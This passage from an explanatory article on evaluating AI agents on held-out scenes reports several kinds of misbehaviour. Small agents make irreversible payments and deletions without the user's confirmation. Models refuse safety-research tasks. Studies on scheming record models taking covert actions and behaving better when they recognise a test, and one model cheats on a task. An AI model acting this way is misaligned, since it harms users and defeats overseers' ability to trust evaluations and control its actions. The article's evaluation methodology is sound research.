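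More than half of Nemotron-Terminal's average gain on the outside benchmarks comes from one of them, the medical-records benchmark, where its score rose from 6.8 to 62.6 per cent. On code editing, it scored 24.9 per cent, 4 points below the untrained backbone.

### From small open models to frontier models

Most of these experiments trained models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters in one or two environments. Developers of the strongest commercial models train far larger models on undisclosed mixtures of tasks, so these results apply more directly to a company that fine-tunes an open model on its own work. Training on BabyAI more than halved one model's WebShop score, so such a company should test its model before and after training on the other tasks it uses the model for.

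Extrapolating to larger models is risky because results can change even between two small ones. With Qwen2.5, the average gain outside the training environment was almost the same for the smaller model (3.3 points) and the larger (3.4). But TextCraft was the worst training environment for transfer with the smaller model (−0.7 points) and the best with the larger (+6.7). Wei and colleagues found a similar reversal when instruction tuning helped their largest model on held-out tasks but harmed the small ones. A result from a 7-billion-parameter model may therefore not even predict whether a frontier model would gain or lose.

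The studies also differ in breadth of training. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, training in a second environment added little to average transfer, but we can't infer from this what training in hundreds would do. The GLM 4.6 study was closer to that scale and found larger gains outside the training environment, but it also used a different backbone, environment and reward, so we can't attribute the larger gains to scale.

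Outsiders usually can't tell which scenes supplied a commercial model's training tasks, and they have no score from before the training. They can only compare finished models, which can be misleading. On new CoreCraft tasks, the trained GLM 4.6 scored 36.8 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 7.2. On Toolathlon, GLM 4.6 placed between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok-4. Someone who saw only the CoreCraft scores, and didn't know which model had been trained there, would have expected GLM 4.6 to be far ahead of Haiku on other work too.

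## When scores on new scenes rise, what caused the rise?

The six-app team's agent gained 12 points on notes and payments, two apps it had never practised. It may have learned something about handling new apps. It could also have learned to write tool calls in the right format, become a slightly better model overall, or wasted fewer steps. Or the team may have happened to pick the version that did best on those two apps. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which lead to different forecasts for a seventh app.

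Several of these causes can operate at once, so a control experiment usually measures how much of the gain one of them accounts for.

### Learning the interface

A model that writes its tool calls in a format the harness can't read will fail an item even if it could otherwise do the task. The apps in a benchmark usually share one harness, so an agent that learns the format on email and calendar apps can score higher on a held-out payments app without learning anything about new apps.

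Changing the harness can move a score as much as training does. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran existing models through one shared harness and compared the results with scores from the benchmarks' own harnesses. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on a set of database tasks rose from 36.7 to 63.3 per cent, largely because structured tool calls replaced a text format that had caused parsing failures. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the same model rose from 20.0 to 55.7 per cent, while GPT-4o fell from 61.2 to 28.7 per cent. The prompts and other settings also changed, so these differences can't be attributed to the call format alone.

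In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee and colleagues separate task competence (knowing how to solve the task) from interface competence (being able to carry out the solution through a given harness). They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two kinds of examples. The first were successful solutions recorded through other harnesses, which contained task knowledge but no practice with the test harness. The second, which they call rehearsal, gave practice with the test harness but spelled out every step. For example, one exercise told the model to list the files in a folder, then create a file named after the first one.

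The table shows success rates in the test harness, averaged over four training runs.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Solutions only | Rehearsal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, function calls over several rounds | 44.6% | 12.8% | 31.1% | 56.8% |
| MedAgentBench, medical records | 5.0% | 6.2% | 12.3% | 40.5% |
| Reasoning Gym, easier puzzles | 18.8% | 20.2% | 19.7% | 39.1% |

On BFCL, training on solutions alone made the model much worse. In the weakest runs, about 40 per cent of its turns contained a call in a format it had just practised instead of the one the test required. With rehearsal added, the model did better than before training, so it had learned something from the solutions but couldn't use it through that harness without rehearsal. Rehearsal doesn't seem to have leaked the answers. On MedAgentBench, the rehearsal exercises covered four of the ten kinds of task, and on the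 other six the combined training still reached 42.2 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for solutions or rehearsal alone.

A flat OOD score can therefore hide knowledge that would transfer if the agent could operate the interface. A rising score can also come mostly from the interface, as another Reasoning Gym result suggests. Rehearsal there consisted of copying a supplied answer into a file. When a 32-billion-parameter model recorded these exercises instead of a 4-billion-parameter one, training on them raised the small model's puzzle score from 18.8 to 48.8 per cent. Full training, with solutions from three harnesses including the test harness, reached 56.6. Copying practice alone thus produced about four fifths of the full gain, although it taught the model nothing about the puzzles. (The small model may also have picked up some of the larger one's working style, and better-recorded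 exercises made little difference on the other two benchmarks.)

Another way to test the interface explanation is to keep the tasks the same and change the harness. Lee and colleagues trained a model with GRPO through MedAgentBench's own harness, and its score there rose from 36.1 to 59.8 per cent. On the same test tasks through three other harnesses, the gains were 0, 1 and 7 points. A scene split that used only one harness would have shown the 24-point gain, but not how little of it carried over to other harnesses. The model could still have learned some task knowledge that it was unable to express through those harnesses.

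One proposed explanation for the BabyAI result in the last section also involves the interface. The agent may have come to rely on BabyAI's list of valid actions. A small student project tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on BabyAI with and without the list. The two versions scored about the same on BabyAI, and both kept most of their performance when the list was withheld. Adding a similar list to ALFWorld didn't help either version. These results are only weak evidence against the explanation, because every version, including the untrained one, scored about 1 per cent on ALFWorld, and the earlier large loss on WebShop was in a 7-billion-parameter model.

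The six-app team could also train a rehearsal-only agent on instructions such as "Call list_events for 3 May, then pass the first event's number to delete_event", using only the four training apps. Suppose this agent passes 33 per cent of the notes and payments items, compared with 26 per cent for the untrained model. About 7 of the 12 points the fully trained agent gained could then come from practice with the interface, leaving 5 for other explanations.

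### General improvement

Training may also improve skills that every item requires, such as following long instructions or keeping track of earlier results. In that case, ID and OOD scores should rise together. The gain on notes and payments would be real, but it wouldn't show that the training prepared the agent especially well for new apps.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a surprisingly regular version of this pattern in image models. For *Accuracy on the Line*, they trained and tested more than 3,000 models on several pairs of ID and OOD datasets. When they plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, the points often fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 models tested on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the line accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in OOD accuracy on the scale they used. Training longer, adding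 data or changing settings moved models along the line but rarely off it.

A method that raises the OOD score by moving a model along the line has improved it in general. A method that lifts the model above the line has done something more specific for OOD performance. Researchers introduced the term "effective robustness" in 2020 for this excess:

effective robustness = actual OOD score − OOD score predicted from the ID score

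The line relating ID accuracy to OOD accuracy doesn't hold for every dataset or every kind of model. On tissue images from different hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95 per cent ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from 50 per cent (chance level) to 95 per cent. On wildlife photographs, models pretrained on other images followed a different line from models trained from scratch. These were all image models, so researchers need to fit a new line for an agent benchmark.

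### Drawing the line for agents

To draw a line relating OOD scores to ID scores, a team needs both scores for a range of agents tested on the same items, such as agents trained with different methods or saved at different points in training. The team converts the scores to log-odds, because a line in percentages would eventually pass 0 or 100, then fits the line without the agent it wants to assess.

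The AppWorld scores that Fang and colleagues published are enough for a rough attempt. For their 4-billion-parameter model, a least-squares line through 12 training methods other than ToolCompass is

log-odds of OOD success = 0.84 × log-odds of ID success − 0.33

| Method | ID score | Predicted OOD score | Actual OOD score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.3% | 48.9% | 56.8% | +8.0 |
| LOOP | 65.9% | 55.6% | 59.0% | +3.4 |
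| MatchTIR | 69.1% | 58.6% | 54.0% | −4.7 |
| ToolCompass | 70.6% | 60.1% | 64.8% | +4.6 |

ToolCompass has the highest OOD score, but it exceeds the score predicted from its ID performance by less than plain GRPO does. The predicted OOD score is 11 points higher for ToolCompass than for GRPO, while the actual score is 8 points higher. On this evidence, general improvement could account for the whole gain. ToolCompass is still the better agent to use on Amazon and Gmail because it succeeds more often there, whereas effective robustness measures only the excess over the prediction.

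The line is a poor fit. Its slope depends heavily on the two weakest methods, which scored 39 and 45 per cent on ID tasks. Among the other ten, ID and OOD scores are slightly negatively correlated (about −0.2), so a better ID score hardly predicts a better OOD score. Fitting a reliable line would require more agents spread across the whole range, ideally including the untrained model and several stages of training.

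Other evidence on agents consists mainly of rankings. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 149-team competition for agents that handle industrial maintenance. Among 20 teams on its planning track, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69, where 1 would mean the same order. Among 13 teams on the execution track it was −0.13, but with so few teams the true value could plausibly lie between −0.64 and 0.45. The paper also cites correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between agent rankings on different benchmarks. These correlations look much weaker than those in the image results, though rankings discard information and none of these comparisons was a clean scene split.

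ID scores can also rise without any clear change in OOD scores. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models on questions about what other people believe. The models made large gains on the practised tests, but their scores on an unseen test stayed between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, compared with 59.2 before training. These models weren't agents, but the result shows that a large ID gain doesn't guarantee any general improvement.

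### Skills shared between old and new scenes

An OOD gain may come from skills, such as searching, that carry over from old apps to new ones. If so, the gain should be largest on items whose functions also occurred in training and small on items that require functions that did not.

ToolCompass is meant to encourage this kind of transfer. After ordinary GRPO training, Fang and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of its tool calls were grouped mainly by app. Two Amazon calls were close together even if they did different jobs, and searches in different apps were far apart. ToolCompass adds a training objective that groups the calls by function instead.

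For each call, it takes the model's internal state at the end of the call and uses a small extra network to turn it into a direction, z. Each kind of function k has a reference direction, μₖ, which is a running average over calls of that kind. The closer z is to a reference direction, the higher the probability assigned to that function:

P(k | z) = exp(μₖ · z / τ) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼ · z / τ)

Here μₖ · z is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and τ sets how quickly the probability falls as the angle grows. One part of the objective raises the probability of the call's labelled function, which pulls song searches and product searches together, and another part pushes different functions apart. The model still learns from GRPO's reward for completed tasks. The extra network isn't needed after training.

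Fang and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of using the same function labels. The figures are percentage-point gains over GRPO on AppWorld.

| Use of the function labels | ID gain | OOD gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | +10.7 | +0.5 |
| Standard contrastive learning | +2.4 | +4.8 |
| ToolCompass | +12.3 | +7.9 |

The classifier only had to identify each call's function. It helped on familiar apps but hardly at all on new ones, so access to the labels alone doesn't explain ToolCompass's OOD gain. Contrastive learning, which pulls calls with the same label together and pushes the rest apart, did more for new apps, though 4.8 points is within the margin of error. This pattern fits the idea that grouping similar functions across apps helps an agent transfer its skills.

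A stricter test would keep ToolCompass's objective but shuffle the function labels among the tools. If the OOD gain remained, shared functions could not be the reason. A team could also remove one kind of function from training while keeping the number of items the same, for example by replacing every shopping item in the six-app benchmark that involves placing an order with one that only searches or compares products. A large drop in payments scores, with little change in notes scores, would suggest that practice at placing orders had helped the agent send money.

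Fang and colleagues' cross-dataset experiment tests transfer over a greater distance. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on one benchmark and tested it on both.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | ToolCompass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | AppWorld | 57.2 | 66.4 | +9.2 |
| FTRL | AppWorld | 53.0 | 60.5 | +7.5 |
| FTRL | FTRL | 38.9 | 49.7 | +10.8 |
| AppWorld | FTRL | 35.7 | 42.3 | +6.6 |

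Most of ToolCompass's advantage remained after the switch. The two benchmarks have different tools and interfaces, since an AppWorld agent writes short Python programs while an FTRL agent makes standard tool calls. Practice with particular apps or one call format therefore can't explain the whole advantage. Shared skills or general improvement could, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. Scores from the untrained model and from an unrelated task, such as summarising documents, would help distinguish them. A general improvement might also improve the summaries, whereas a better grasp of search functions probably wouldn't.

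### Better use of the step budget

Most agent benchmarks limit the number of steps. In AppWorld, the agent has 40 turns and fails if it runs out before finishing, even if its approach would have worked. Training that cuts useless calls can therefore raise the score without teaching the agent to do anything new.

Fang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol sort agents' calls on AppWorld's OOD tasks into three kinds. A direct call does something the task requires. A useful trial explores and turns up relevant new information, such as an informative error message. An unproductive trial is irrelevant or repeats something the agent already knows. The model's labels matched the final human-reviewed labels for 86 per cent of a sample of 200 calls.

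| Agent | All calls per task | Useful trials | Direct and unproductive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.6 | 10.5 | 21.1 |
| MatchTIR | 20.9 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| ToolCompass | 26.5 | 12.6 | 13.9 |

ToolCompass cut unproductive trials from 12.8 to 4.1 per task while useful trials rose by about two, which supports the step-budget explanation. However, MatchTIR passed fewer OOD tasks than GRPO, even though it made the fewest calls and rarely reached the turn limit. It had learned to follow known solutions closely and tried few things that might have taught it about an unfamiliar app. Saving steps seems to help only if the agent still takes the steps it needs to explore.

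The task of buying and gift-wrapping earbuds illustrates the difference. The GRPO agent found the information it needed, but 16 of its 35 listed calls were unproductive and it ran out of turns before paying. It might have succeeded with more turns. MatchTIR's agent gave up after 15 calls without trying to pay, so more turns would not have helped it. ToolCompass's agent completed the order in 29 calls, five of them unproductive.

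A team can test whether the step budget explains the gain by running the agents from before and after training with limits of 20, 40 and 80 turns, which needs no new training. If the gain nearly disappears at 80, the older agent could do the tasks but needed more turns. If the gain is similar at all three limits, the step budget had little to do with it. The team should also check how many of the newly passed items the older agent had failed by running out of turns. An efficiency gain is still worth having if users will face the same limit, since every extra call takes time and money.

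### Repeated selection on the test scenes

A team that picks the best of many versions by their scores on the test scenes will report a score that is too high, as in the earlier example with ten candidates. The part of the winner's lead that comes from luck should disappear on new items from the same scenes, but any part that comes from settings suited to those scenes may disappear only on new scenes. Yu and colleagues list this kind of selection among the causes of unfair OOD comparisons.

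In the maintenance competition, the planning teams' average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden evaluation than on the public one. Patel and colleagues note that the 20 teams had only eight different public scores between them, so the public ranking could only partly separate them. Selection may have contributed to the drop, but scores would also have dropped if the hidden tasks were harder.

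Selection more plausibly explains ToolCompass's gain on FTRL, where Fang and colleagues tuned the settings on the test split, than its gain on AppWorld, where they didn't. On AppWorld, they added ToolCompass to three training methods at two model sizes, and the OOD score rose by 3 to 11 points in all six comparisons. Choosing a lucky version is unlikely to produce such a consistent result. However, all six comparisons used the same two held-out apps, Amazon and Gmail, so the method could still suit those apps better than others.

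To find out what caused the rise, a team needs a scene that played no part in any decision. The team freezes the agent and all its settings, runs the old and new versions once on that scene, and publishes the result whatever it is. It should also report how many versions it tried on the original test scenes, since readers can't otherwise judge how much of the best version's score may be due to luck.

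### A transferable way of handling unfamiliar tools

The most interesting possibility is that the agent has learned how to learn a new tool. It might read the documentation before acting, try a function it is unsure about on something harmless, or change its approach after an error. These habits could help even in an app whose functions have no equivalent in training.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) tries to train this ability with meta-reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to adapt to a task through experience, so exploring early can help it later. The agent trains on four of ALFWorld's six chores, with cooling an object and moving two objects held out. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 58.1 per cent on cooling an object and 36.0 per cent on moving two objects, and the meta-trained agent scored about 23 and 14 points higher, respectively. It also did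 better on the chores used in training, but by a notably smaller margin.

Better exploration could explain this pattern, but the agent may instead have become better at transferring its household skills. Cooling an object is very similar to heating one, which the agent had practised, and moving two objects repeats another chore it had practised.

ToolCompass's useful trials also fit this explanation. So does its result on FTRL questions that need held-out kinds of function, where it solved more of the required parts than GRPO did. Training included no examples of those functions, so a shared function can't fully explain that result unless the labels missed some overlap.

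If the agent had learned to reason through unfamiliar situations, reasoning before each action should help more as training continues. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, tested this by running agents at successive stages of training, both with and without written reasoning before each action. Performance improved in both conditions, and on unseen ALFWorld tasks the advantage of reasoning stayed about the same. Much of the gain was therefore available without written reasoning, which counts against improved reasoning as the main cause. An agent could instead have learned a habit, such as checking the documentation first, that it follows without reasoning about it.

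A more direct test needs an app built for the purpose. The six-app team could invent one that manages a beehive, with functions and rules unlike those in the other apps, and leave one rule out of the documentation. The agent could learn that rule only from an error message. The team would then run both the untrained and trained agents under two conditions, once with informative error messages and once with only the word "failed". If training had taught the agent to learn from feedback, its gain over the untrained agent should be much larger with the informative messages. To check that the gain didn't come just from familiarity with the harness, the team could run the rehearsal-only agent on the same app.

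### Predictions and controls

| Explanation for the OOD gain | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the interface | Fewer format errors in every scene, and a smaller gain in an unfamiliar format | Train a rehearsal-only agent, and test the same items through another harness |
| General improvement | ID, OOD and perhaps unrelated scores rise together | Fit an ID-OOD line to other agents, and add an unrelated task |
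| Shared skills | The gain is largest on items that need practised functions | Remove one kind of function from training, or shuffle the function labels |
| Better use of the step budget | The gain comes from items on which the older agent ran out of turns | Run both agents with several turn limits |
| Repeated selection | The gain shrinks on fresh items or fresh scenes | Fix all settings, then test once on a scene that influenced no decision |
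| A transferable way of handling unfamiliar tools | More useful trials and better recovery from errors, even with no shared functions | Build an app with unfamiliar rules, and vary how informative its error messages are |

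## What can held-out scenes show about safe behaviour?

After training, the six-app agent still fails 62 per cent of the notes and payments items. If it gives up halfway, the user loses a few minutes, but if it sends Dana's money to a stranger, the user may never get it back. Each counts as one failed item in the success rate, so a team that wants to know whether its agent is safe in a new app has to count harmful failures separately.

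Harmful failures tend to be rare, and the tolerable rate may be very low. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a day with a 1 per cent error rate makes ten wrong payments a day. The number of wrong payments can also fall simply because the agent never opens the payments app.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues describe a UK AI Security Institute test of whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with the research. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so the refusal is not evidence that the model would have done the work honestly.

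### From office tools to an online shop

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, measured success and safety together on a held-out scene. They fine-tuned small open models on a simulated office assistant with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, email and task lists. They tested the models on a simulated online shop, whose 17 tools share no names or arguments with the office tools. Training also included about 15,000 public examples of tool use, some of which may have involved other shops, so online shopping may not have been entirely new to the models.

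The main safety rule is that the agent must propose any call it can't take back, because the call deletes data, reaches other people or moves money, and wait for the user to confirm. Two other rules forbid the agent from repeating an action such as a payment and from changing something without first reading its current state. The agent's instructions state these rules in both the office and the shop. A program replays the agent's calls and counts violations, and a task is considered solved only if the agent broke no rule.

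There are three test sets. The first has 498 new tasks of the nine kinds used in training. The second has 775 office tasks. These cover the original nine kinds and eight new ones, and the agent's list of tools includes some irrelevant ones. The third has 547 shop tasks. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after the main form of training. The violation rates for the shop are calculated from published averages, and the rate before training is approximate.

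| Test set | Tasks | Solved before | Solved after | Violations per 100 tasks before | Violations per 100 tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, practised kinds | 498 | 52.6% | 99.2% | 19 | below 0.5 |
| Office, practised and new kinds | 775 | 51.7% | 81.5% | 15 | 0.4 |
| Online shop | 547 | 74.4% | 82.6% | about 2 | about 9 |

In the office, the agent became more capable and safer. In the shop, it solved more tasks but broke the rules more often. Irreversible calls without confirmation rose from 7 to 24, and the share of tasks in which the agent changed something unrelated to the request rose from 2.2 to 7.7 per cent.

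The second test set mixes practised and new kinds of task, so its overall result needs careful interpretation. The average success rate rose from 46.3 to 99.3 per cent on the nine practised kinds, but only from 57.3 to 59.7 per cent on the eight new ones. Nearly all of the 30-point overall gain therefore came from kinds of task the agent had practised.

The unconfirmed call rate was 24 in 547 tasks, but the failures were concentrated in purchases. The trained agents paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved buying an item, and sometimes paid again if the user then complained about the wording of the answer. Somebody who uses the agent mainly to buy things therefore faces a far higher risk than the average.

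### Success and caution side by side

Kovalenko and Redchych tried several other forms of training. The table shows some of their results on the shop.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Irreversible calls without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74.4% | 7 |
| Main training | 82.6% | 24 |
| Tool descriptions also state each tool's effect | 83.9% | 19 |
| Extra practice at declining when no offered tool fits | 73.9% | 64 |
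| Further training to prefer good actions over bad ones | 67.1% | 5 |
| Falcon3-3B, untrained | 8.2% | 2 |
| Main training | 35.4% | 39 |
| Extra practice at declining when a tool is missing | 17.4% | 0 |

The fourth Qwen agent is about as good as the untrained model when judged by success alone, but it made nine times as many irreversible calls without asking.

The last agent has a perfect safety record because it made almost no calls, an average of 0.01 per task, down from 6.20 after the main training. It still solved 17.4 per cent of the tasks, probably because some requests in the shop need no action, such as an order for an out-of-stock product. The low count for untrained Falcon3-3B may also be misleading, since the model solves 8 per cent of tasks and may seldom get as far as a payment.

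A designer can detect excessive caution by including tasks that an overcautious agent would fail. In one kind of office task, the user asks the agent to cancel an event and adds that there is no need to ask first. The Qwen model solved 32 per cent of these before training and all of them after the main training. For the payments app, the six-app team could report how often the agent paid correctly with approval, how often it paid without approval, and how often it never reached the payment.

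Kovalenko and Redchych think the agents tied the habit of asking to the names of the office tools, when it should have depended on what a tool does. To fix this, they stated each tool's effect in its description and renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples, but unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. Unconfirmed calls also rose after the main training in the three other small models they tested, so the problem isn't limited to one base model. But all four models have at most 4 billion parameters, and results from one shop can't show how the habit would transfer to a bank or a hospital.

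The violation count also misses some harm. The simulated user approves every proposal it recognises, even one to act on the wrong thing, and the checker then records the action as confirmed. One version of the trained agent deleted the wrong one of two events with the same title in 12 of 29 tasks. That version had only about two recorded violations in the whole set of 775, so most of those deletions must have counted as safe.

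### The rule of three

When a test produces no harmful failures, the usual standard error is useless because it is zero whether the test had 5 items or 5,000.

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is q. The chance that it gets through n independent items without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of q for which this chance is 5 per cent, since an agent with a higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms of (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n · ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

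upper bound ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 30 items, the bound is 10 per cent, so the agent could still get one payment in ten wrong. With no failures in 500 items, the bound is 0.6 per cent, or six wrong payments in every 1,000. A team that wants a bound of one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 items with no failures.

Only items in which the agent could fail count towards n. If 30 of the 500 items involve a payment, the bound on wrong payments is 10 per cent, not 0.6 per cent. Items that the agent refused don't count either.

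The items must also be independent, and items from the same scene often aren't. Replacing n with the effective sample size roughly corrects for this. The table shows the correction for 500 clean items, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between items from the same scene.

| Arrangement of 500 items | Effective sample | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 500 | 0.6% |
| 20 scenes of 25 | 147 | 2% |
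| 5 scenes of 100 | 46 | 7% |
| 2 scenes of 250 | 19 | 16% |

For 30 items split between two scenes, the bound rises from 10 per cent to more than 20.

The team can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because every item had the same result. It could be much higher than 0.1 if the agent tends to ask before every payment in some apps and before none in others. In the extreme case, two clean apps amount to two observations, and solving (1 − q)² = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 78 per cent on the share of apps in which the agent fails. More scenes help only if they really differ, and grouping them by name, as AgentPolicyForge does, doesn't guarantee that.

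Even a correct bound applies only to the kind of task in the test. One of Kovalenko and Redchych's Qwen agents, which had extra practice at declining when a tool was missing, broke no safety rule in the 775 office tasks. If those tasks were independent, the rule of three would put its violation rate below 0.4 per cent. In the shop, the same agent made 42 irreversible calls without confirmation in 547 tasks, or nearly 8 per 100 tasks.

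### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, used many more held-out settings in a joint experiment. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt to train models not to scheme, that is, not to pretend to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Because hidden aims are hard to observe, the experimenters counted covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

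Researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to refuse and raise the problem openly if it can't comply. The tests were 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments in total. Different researchers built the test environments independently of the training environments, using different methods and aiming at different uses, so the two sets are less likely to share templates or other habits of a single design team.

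| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

This is roughly a 30-fold drop, and the range of environments makes it much stronger evidence of transfer than a result from one shop would be. OpenAI adds that rare but serious failures remained. Its announcement doesn't give task success rates alongside these figures, so we can't tell from it whether the trained models also refused more often or did less.

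Deception fell less, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent, in a set of conversations chosen to represent real use of ChatGPT. OpenAI measured deception differently there, so the two results aren't directly comparable. OpenAI does not fully understand why the drop was smaller.

One possible reason is that the models recognised the tests. The experimenters checked this by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted such remarks. Models also recognised tests more often after the training than before it, so some of the drop from 13 to 0.4 per cent may reflect better recognition rather than greater honesty. OpenAI found that ordinary reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities also made recognition more common.

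A scene split offers little protection against this. It can keep every app and job in the test out of training, but the training and held-out scenes are usually all artificial. A model that has learned to behave well whenever its surroundings look artificial would do well on all 180 environments, and would not encounter real surroundings until it was in use.

### How often models recognise a test

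The published rates vary a lot between models and tests. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for an earlier GPT-5.5 checkpoint. In the South China Morning Post article *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that the rates for Chinese models rose from near zero to close to those of US models within months.

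A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites UK government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 and 11 per cent. Since disclosure can fall while recognition rises, the drop from 43 to 16 per cent for the GPT models is weak evidence that they recognise fewer tests.

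Researchers can also look in a model's internal activations for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models, and the classifiers could tell test prompts from deployment prompts in all six, with an AUC above 0.7. As in Fomin's study of malicious prompts, the classifiers may partly be detecting which collection a prompt came from. Their success also doesn't prove that a model uses the distinction when it acts.

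The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The agents had to respond to things like warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

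Hsu and Arnesen also told an agent about the test. Saying only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, and naming a false purpose shifted it substantially in the opposite direction. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. For instance, a model that mistakes a warning for a test of its persistence might continue despite the warning.

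A small experiment on a newer model found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The line hints at the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. The experiment covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

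The six-app team could run its payments items in three versions: with no remark, with a remark that the task is a test, and with a remark that the test is about asking before paying. If the agent asks much more often in the third version, its safety score depends on whether it guesses what the team is looking for. If it asks about equally often in all three, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have guessed the purpose each time.

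The team could learn more from real use, with a person approving each payment before any money moves. It would count how often the agent tried to pay without asking and compare that rate with the test's. Before release, the team could make the test more like real use. OpenAI developed a method called Deployment Simulation partly for this purpose, and has extended it to agents that use tools.
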